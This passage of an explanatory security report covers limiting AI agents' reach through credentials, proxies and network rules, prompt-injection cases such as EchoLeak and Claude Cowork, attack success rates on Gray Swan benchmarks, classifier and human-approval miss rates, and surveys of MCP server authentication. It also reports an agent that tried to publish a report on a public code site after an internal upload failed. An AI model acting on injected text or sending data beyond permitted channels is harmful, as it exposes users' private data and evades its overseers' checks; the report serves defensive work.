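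| Request | Credential | Proxy | Network | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's payslip | Permits it | Forwards it | Delivers it | Yes |
| Read Ben's payslip | Doesn't permit it | Forwards it | Delivers it | No |
| Email Ana's payslip to a stranger | Permits it | Refuses it | Delivers it | No |
| Copy Ana's payslip to an old file server | None needed | Forwards it | Has no connection | No |

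The formula holds only if every route out of the agent goes through all three limits. If a second route avoids the proxy, the agent's reach grows to (*C* ∩ *P* ∩ *N*₁) ∪ (*C* ∩ *N*₂), where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the requests that each route can deliver. Such routes are easy to miss. In the EchoLeak demonstration, the agent made no tool call, and data left when the application displayed its answer. An attacker can also enlarge *C* by giving the agent another credential, as PromptArmor did with Claude Cowork.

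OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds a measure called the maximum completed effect, the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If an agent can prepare a payment of any size but a person has to release it, the agent can complete only a draft, however many accounts it can reach.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has 20,000 customers with 50 records each, or 1,000,000 records in all, and an assistant that answers questions about the records. If the assistant uses one shared key, it can reach all 1,000,000 records in every session. If it uses the signed-in customer's own token, it can reach only that customer's 50. If the signed-in user is a support employee who serves every customer, the assistant can reach all 1,000,000 with that employee's token.

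If an attacker gets hostile text into the sessions of 1,000 customers and it works in 1% of them, the attacker gets the data of about 10 customers when each session uses the customer's own token. At 50 records per customer, that is 500 records. With a shared key, one success can expose everything the key can reach, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%.

| Credential | Sessions that read the text | Records in reach of each session | Chance of at least one success | Average number of records exposed |
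|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.996% | Almost 1,000,000 |
| Customers' own tokens | 1,000 | 50 | 99.996% | 500 |
| One support employee's token | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

On average, a single support session exposes 20 times as many records as all 1,000 customer sessions combined. The firm could cut that session's exposure to 50 records by limiting the employee's assistant to the customer whose case is open.

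The table assumes that a successful attacker takes everything within reach. A proxy could slow this down by limiting how many records a session can read each hour. At 200 records an hour, a session would need about 208 days to copy the whole database.

The calculation also assumes that success in one session doesn't change the chance of success in another, which is doubtful when all the sessions run the same model on the same text. At the other extreme, there might be a 1% chance that the text works in every session and a 99% chance that it works in none. With customers' own tokens, the average loss is still 500 records, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing 50,000. With the shared key, the chance of losing everything drops from near certainty to 1%, though the attacker can rewrite the text and try again.

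### Harm within permitted access

An attacker can do damage without ever making the agent exceed its permissions.

The agent can read more of the user's own data than the task needs. If Ana asks for a summary of today's mail, her token probably also lets the agent read last year's. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before the agent sends a message doesn't undo a sensitive read or stop the data from leaving by another permitted path.

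A manipulated agent can still send data it has access to through channels the company allows, such as a shared document. An agent can also expose data without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt.

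An agent can make harmful changes wherever it has write access. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for.

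Some writes also affect the agent's later work. Many agents keep notes or memory between sessions, and Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved there loads again each time the agent starts. A token that expires after an hour doesn't prevent this, because the next session gets a new token.

Finally, the agent can give a false answer, which requires no permission. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) counts such misinformation among the less serious results of prompt injection. That is often right, but not if an accountant asks for a supplier's bank details and the agent gives the attacker's. The accountant then makes the payment with their own access, which the limits on the agent don't cover.

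### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted content can then get the agent to read the private data and send it to them.

The overlap formula doesn't reveal this danger because it applies to one request at a time. A company therefore also has to examine the requests an agent can make in combination.

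It is hard to list every way an agent can send data out. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or give the user a link to click. A single tool can combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, as GitHub's MCP server did in Invariant Labs' demonstration. Software companies have usually responded to reports of such attacks by closing the outward channel in their own product. They can't do this for someone who connects one company's mail tool to another's web browser, and Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools in this way.

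Stopping an agent from sending data out is usually the restriction that reduces its usefulness least. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison likes the design because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode removes some functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk.

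#### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned the same idea into a design rule in October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

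Property C is broader than Willison's outward channel because it includes changes such as deleting a file, so the rule also covers attacks that destroy data instead of stealing it. Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email agent. An attacker could send spam that manipulates the agent into forwarding the user's inbox. To prevent this, the developer could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), run it in a test environment without real data (removing B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (restricting C).

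| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer restricts the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | Its browser has no saved logins, and it gets little private information beyond the user's request |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits only material by approved authors |

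Per-user tokens, proxies and private links mostly restrict B and C. None of them keeps hostile text out of Ana's inbox, although a proxy that checks returned content may catch some of it.

Meta also allows an agent's properties to change during a session. The agent might research on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. By then, it may already have read a hostile page. Cutting off communication prevents a leak, but a manipulated agent could still damage the internal systems if it can edit them, so the company would have to remove write access too.

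Having only two of the properties doesn't make an agent safe. The research assistant has no private data to lose, but a hostile page could still make it submit forms or send spam. The coding agent depends on its filter, which can let in a stranger's text if an approved author pastes it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, such as when a user approves a warning without reading it.

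### How often does manipulation succeed?

How often attacks on an agent succeed depends on the model, the number of attempts and how much the attacker can learn from each one. Gray Swan, a security company, runs many of the published tests. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adjusted the attack based on earlier results.

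An older model, Opus 4.5, did much worse. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on it in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The two benchmarks may differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to progress.

By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models' scores were too close to perfect to distinguish the models. Anthropic now reports Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which uses attacks from public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, including theft of private data, destruction of data and unintended payments.

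| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust. Attackers succeeded against it 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and against most of the others between 24% and 53% of the time. Fable 5.1 was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts. They never succeeded in the scenarios where it called tools directly.

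These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. In July, Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The figure was 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

#### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic warns that a benchmark of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to attack particular scenarios. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then had it attack newer models 200 times in each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

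This is a severe test, since real attackers rarely know the exact task and may be noticed after a few dozen failures. But the resulting figure is much higher than the 0.1% for the same model. The result also shows that attempts can be far from independent. If each attempt had independently had a 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken every scenario, but nine were never broken.

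Part of the 9.26% may be due to an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. When a classifier flags a request as dangerous cyber or biology work, the request goes to Opus 4.8, and the September tests were the first to include this fallback. In July, without it, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. In September, the figure for Opus 5 was 2.68%. Gray Swan may also have trained a stronger attacker, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. On the benchmark of known attacks, the fallback made almost no difference.

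### What added checks achieve

Anthropic's products add two kinds of check around the model. Probes inspect what tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In auto mode, a classifier also examines each tool call before it runs and blocks those that seem dangerous, so an attack has to get past both checks.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts without the checks | With the checks |
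|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, attacked by Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% (probes only) |
| Browser use, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% (auto mode) |
| Browser use, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Tools and browser, 72 scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (OpenAI's Auto-review) |

Anthropic ran the browser tests itself and commissioned the last test from Trajectory Labs. In that test, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even without the checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%.

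Zero successes is an excellent result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. They weren't fully independent, since each scenario was repeated ten times. If the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of those an agent might meet, up to about 4% of those scenarios could still be vulnerable. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7 rather than the models it tested.

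Classifiers miss some attacks that don't look dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The improvement carried over to a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't predict what share of harmful actions get through in ordinary use.

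#### Rules for each call and for each piece of data

Other systems replace some of the model's judgement with exact rules. CaMeL, for example, tracks where each value came from, so it could refuse to send a private contract to an address found in a stranger's email, even if the agent is allowed to send mail and the address looks normal.

This addresses the combination Willison warns about, but it interferes with legitimate work when the user wants the agent to use an address from an email. In the AgentDojo tests by Sharma, Lin and colleagues, the agent completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL and the same number with Progent's rules for each call.

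It is less clear how many attacks such rules stop. The AgentDojo comparison couldn't measure this, and the reductions in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* come from one small model, so they can't be compared with the figures for Fable 5.1. As models get better at resisting standard attacks, researchers need stronger attacks to find out whether the surrounding rules help.

### Can people catch the rest?

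Meta's rule relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, and many products use approval as their main safeguard. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier count and 97% by August 2026. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so high approval rates alone don't show carelessness.

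In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers also became less attentive with practice, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Combining human review with the classifier would hardly have helped, because people caught only six commands that auto mode allowed.

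The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers with their own code and credentials, which might have made them careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful. Real users don't seem especially vigilant either. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some people choose this to avoid constant prompts, although it is unsafe in most situations.

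Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but notes that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's prompt injection results. He also worries that an agent may install a software package for an apparently good reason and the package may steal data. A check on the installation command may not detect anything unusual.

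People seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans are probably rejected over quality, not safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read a plan before answering. However, users usually approve a plan before the agent has read the hostile text, so later changes to the plan still need a separate check.

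Companies can also ask people for approval less often. A sandbox that let Claude Code work freely in its own folder and blocked the network by default cut approval requests by 84%. For the requests that remain, OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the effect of the action, the resource it affects and the destination. A request to "send 1,000,000 customer records to an outside address" is much harder to approve out of habit than a request to use a familiar mail tool.

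### Hard boundaries or more robust models first?

Anthropic recommends containing the agent's environment first and shaping the model's behaviour second. A boundary outside the model works the same way against a careless user, an attacker or a model error. Models and classifiers only make harmful actions less likely, and attackers can keep trying. Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

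The size of the possible loss matters here, as the example of the invented firm shows. Suppose a better model reduces the attacker's success rate from 1% to 0.1% per session. If the firm keeps its shared key, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent sessions still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once and getting all 1,000,000 records. If the agent uses each customer's own token instead, the same improvement cuts the average loss from 500 records to 50.

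Boundaries still allow some harm, which is the first reason to work on the models themselves. Ana wants her assistant to read and answer her mail, so no token, proxy or network rule can remove both abilities without making it useless to her. Something has to distinguish the replies she would want from those a stranger planted. Exact rules can do part of this, but CaMeL's results suggest that they can block a lot of ordinary work. Someone also has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and users who find the limits annoying may turn them off.

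Anthropic's figures make this case stronger than it was in 2025, when Willison dismissed products that claimed to catch 95% of attacks. An attack success rate of 0.1% is a real improvement for a person whose agent reads one hostile email a month, but it is less reassuring for a company whose agents read millions of messages, or for anyone an attacker has singled out and can study.

Boundaries also fail, as in Claude Cowork, where the model followed hidden instructions and the allowlist let the data through. But an administrator can usually specify what a boundary should block and test whether it does. Once Anthropic's proxy accepted only the session's own token, rewording the instructions could not get another customer's key past it. By contrast, a model that ignores the instructions in one hostile email may still follow those in the next, and the reason can be hard to find.

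When an agent has access that nobody needs, it also makes sense to start with the boundary because users lose nothing. For example, replacing the firm's shared key with customers' tokens cuts the number of records one session can reach by a factor of 20,000, to 50. The drop from 4.7% to 0.1% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 is a factor of about 47, if the two tests are comparable. Cutting access below 50 records would start to remove data that customers want the assistant to use, and a more robust model may then be more useful than another boundary.

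## How widely are these limits used, and what do governments advise?

Most published measurements cover MCP servers on the public internet, which researchers can find and contact without a company's help. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched two indexes of internet-connected machines and found 28,715 possible servers. They contacted each one, and 7,973 answered as working MCP servers. About 41% of these required no authentication to use their tools, 29% relied on a static token or key, and 30% used OAuth.

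The danger is somewhat smaller than the 41% implies. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, gave access to a company's customer database. The company had meant the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. An open server can also become dangerous later. The NSA gives the example of a weather service deployed without restrictions and later reused to process sensitive data.

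The 30% doesn't measure the use of per-user tokens either, because a static key can belong to one person, as GitHub's personal access tokens do. An application can also use OAuth to get its own token that covers everyone's data.

Security companies have published other counts. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is based on published source code. CobaltoSec's *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) and Knostic's *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) are based on tests of live servers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on a count by Bitsight.

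| Source | Published | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (universities) | May 2026 | 7,973 live servers, found through two search engines and contacted | 40.55% no authentication, 29.00% static token or key, 30.45% OAuth |
| Padilla (security company) | August 2026 | 414 live servers, found through 11 sources and tested in July | 91.8% without OAuth |
| SiliconANGLE on Bitsight (security company) | December 2025 | Servers exposed on the internet | Roughly 1,000 with no authorization |
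| Skverer (security company) | October 2025 | Code of more than 5,200 open-source servers | 88% need credentials; 53% rely on static secrets, 8.5% on OAuth |
| Goldberg (security company) | 2025 | 1,862 exposed servers, of which 119 checked by hand | All 119 listed their tools without authentication |

Padilla's 91.8% includes servers that use static keys, so the share open to anyone was smaller. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. Padilla's search included code-sharing sites and package registries where developers post experiments, which may explain some of the gap. Goldberg found servers that list their tools to strangers, but those servers may still refuse to run the tools.

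Many of these servers don't last long. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, but the servers could also have been short-lived experiments. The total number of servers is also uncertain. Censys found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May (*MCP Servers on the Internet*, 2026). It had only started scanning on 24 April, so better coverage probably explains much of the increase.

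Studies of live servers miss those on private networks, so they leave out any company that keeps all its servers behind private links. That could make general practice look worse than it is. But owners of private servers sometimes don't require sign-in because they rely on the network for protection, so these servers are not necessarily more secure. None of these studies counted how many agents work behind a proxy.

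### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, and each had at least one of the nine kinds of flaw they looked for. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was letting an unknown client register itself with any return address, which is where the authorization code goes after the user consents. In 72 cases, the consent page didn't show the user that address. 81 servers did not require a proper proof key. MCP requires clients to use one, but an attacker's client can ignore that rule unless the server enforces it.

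These 119 servers are probably weaker than average, because the researchers tested only servers where clients could register themselves and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. To exploit the most common flaw, attackers also have to get a user to open a link and approve access. Still, the results suggest that many developers built enough of OAuth to make connections work and left out some of the checks.

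Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this kind of self-registration as deprecated in the July revision, replaced by the method in which a client's ID is a web address that leads to a description of the software. Self-registration will keep working for at least twelve months, so servers with the flaw won't disappear soon.

### What MCP leaves to developers

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote servers. The March 2025 revision added OAuth, and later revisions added more rules. Zhou and colleagues think this pace of change helps explain the uneven results, since many servers were built under earlier rules.

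Under the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol still leaves several decisions to whoever builds or runs the software.

| Subject | Rule in the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| Having authorization at all | Optional |
| Following MCP's OAuth rules on a remote server that has authorization | Recommended |
| Checking a token's audience, under those rules | Required |
| Short lifetimes for access tokens | Recommended |
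| Issuing refresh tokens | The authorization server decides |
| Replacing a public client's refresh token after each use | Required |
| Providing a way to revoke tokens | No rule |

Not every MCP server needs to require authorization. A server that offers public documentation doesn't need to know who is reading it, and a local server already runs under the user's own account. But a company can't tell from the label "supports MCP" whether a server checks who is calling. It has to ask about that separately, and also ask how quickly it can cancel a token.

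### The NSA's criticism and the July revision

In May 2026, the NSA wrote that MCP's security was "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The July revision of MCP addresses some of the NSA's points.

| Criticism in May | What the July revision does |
|---|---|
| Authorization is optional | No change |
| The protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity | Removes sessions from the protocol |
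| No required controls on refreshing, revoking or reusing tokens | Requires rotation of public clients' refresh tokens, but has no rule on revocation |
| No way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts | No equivalent, though a server can name the scopes a request needs |
| A trusted server can change what it does without new approval | No requirement to ask the user again |
| Many servers keep poor logs or none | Standardises identifiers for tracing requests, but doesn't require an audit log |
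| Proxies that understand MCP are still immature | Requires each remote request to name its method and tool in a header |

The NSA overstated its point about tokens when it said that the core specification mandated nothing for managing them over their lifetime. The specification's rule on rotating tokens is probably older than the July revision, because it isn't in the list of changes. The NSA's complaint about revocation is still valid.

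With sessions removed from the protocol, attackers can no longer hijack them. But a server that saves a user's work between requests now has to connect that work to the right user itself, for instance by combining the user ID with the handle. Akamai, which sells security services, also says the revision ends session hijacking but leaves developers to build important security boundaries.

When it published the draft in May, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that the new headers let a proxy identify which operation a request is for without inspecting the body. Servers must reject a request if the header and body disagree. Otherwise, an attacker could put a harmless tool's name in the header and a dangerous one in the body. A tool's name alone still doesn't show whether an email is going to a colleague or a stranger.

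The tracing identifiers let an investigator follow one request from the user's application through the MCP server to the systems behind it. If every system records the identifier, this would help match entries across their separate logs. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, from Tigera, another security vendor, concludes that the specification still does not cover agent identity, authorization of each request, delegation or audit.

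Much of the NSA's advice doesn't require changes to the protocol. It recommends sending outbound traffic through an ordinary filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods, and running MCP servers locally when they process private data. It advises companies to log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It also suggests that they scan their own networks for unapproved MCP servers, and repeat the scan because servers may change ports.

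### What six agencies advise

The NSA also published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with ASD's ACSC and four other agencies. The document covers agents in general and goes further than MCP on almost every point.

On identity, they recommend that developers make each agent a distinct principal, with its own keys or certificates, so that other systems can tell it apart from its users and from other agents. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents running, and refuse any unlisted agent or key. Agents should use mutual TLS for every call to a service or another agent, a standard that MCP's ordinary bearer tokens don't meet.

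The agencies want organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is finished. If an agent needs extra rights for part of a task, it should lose them as soon as that part is done. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them.

They also want a central policy system to check the agent's identity and permissions on every request. In one scenario they use to show why, a company connects its customer support agent to an outside scheduling tool and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises the tool and can then use account functions that should have needed a fresh check. The attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company hasn't separated its agents properly.

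For the second half of that scenario, the agencies advise segmenting the system by putting high-risk agents in separate domains and running agents where they can't write to the logs. A check on each request would have helped with the first half, but it can't stop an action the agent has permission to take. The patching agent in their earlier example, for instance, was allowed to delete the firewall logs. For such cases, they recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

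Some of their other suggestions look weaker. They propose that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. Using several agents adds little protection if they all run the same model and read the same hostile text.

#### Low-risk tasks only

Most broadly, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They suggest starting with clearly defined jobs and giving an agent more access in stages, with the option of revoking it. They also suggest considering whether a company could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

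This restriction seems inconsistent with the rest of the document, which sets out detailed controls for high-stakes actions and acknowledges that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies probably intend the restriction for now, and the controls for organisations that go beyond it anyway. They write that, until standards and evaluation methods mature, organisations should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

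Many organisations have already gone beyond this advice. The products in the published incidents could read private email, source code and customers' support cases, all of which are sensitive. For these companies, the advice is more useful for assessing each new connection than for deciding whether to use agents. An agent that summarises public web pages is low-risk until someone connects it to a mailbox, and a company that assessed it only before that change would miss the added risk.

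### Why companies don't use tighter limits

Implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, according to the announcement of the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers also face some obstacles outside their control.

Many services that agents use don't support OAuth. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that MCP tools for such services often ask users for an API key instead. These keys tend to last a long time, and the MCP server's developer can't make the service offer anything better. Even when a service supports OAuth, its scopes may be much broader than the task requires.

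A developer can also put the key in the server, so that callers don't have to supply one. In *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, Wiz reports that the most common problem it found was servers that gave anonymous callers real data from production databases, internal mailboxes and issue trackers, because the deployment included the credentials for those systems. Requiring OAuth would keep strangers out of such a server, but would not by itself separate one user's data from another's.

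#### Work without a user, and repeated consent

Per-user tokens are awkward for long tasks because, as Tabata points out, agents may keep working long after the person who started the task has left. The agents then need refresh tokens, which MCP clients can't count on getting. Model Context Protocol notes that authorization servers behave inconsistently here. Some users have to sign in repeatedly, while some clients get refresh tokens they can't store securely. A developer whose overnight job fails whenever a token expires has a strong reason to switch to a service account.

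Narrow permissions also mean more interruptions. A badly designed server adds to them by listing missing scopes one at a time, so one operation takes several requests. MCP recommends listing them all together. Even so, asking for everything at the start is easier for developers, and users who are tired of prompts may prefer it too.

#### Maintaining lists and logs

An allowlist is only useful while someone maintains it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an incomplete or outdated list can give agents access to resources and commands they shouldn't have. They recommend approving specific versions of tools and regularly checking that they are still secure. That could be a lot of work for a company that uses many small MCP servers, given how quickly Padilla saw them disappear. If the list is too short, ordinary work fails, and the quickest fix is to allow a whole domain.

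Limits can also make it harder for security staff to see what an agent is doing. For instance, the virtual machine in Claude Cowork hid activity from companies' monitoring software. The six agencies add that tools may act outside the part of the system a company monitors, and that full logs of an agent's work are often so long and repetitive that important entries are hard to find.

#### Permissive defaults

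Default settings often allow more access than necessary. Padilla explains that popular hosting platforms give a new MCP server a public address and don't require authentication. MCP doesn't require it either, so a developer can follow the rules and still put a server online with no check on who uses it. AWS's default endpoint policy is also permissive.

Some products, such as Claude Code's sandbox and AWS's AgentCore, give agents no internet access by default. This causes more trouble at first, because a developer has to find out why a connection fails. A permissive default avoids these failures, so the developer may never learn that the agent has access it doesn't need.
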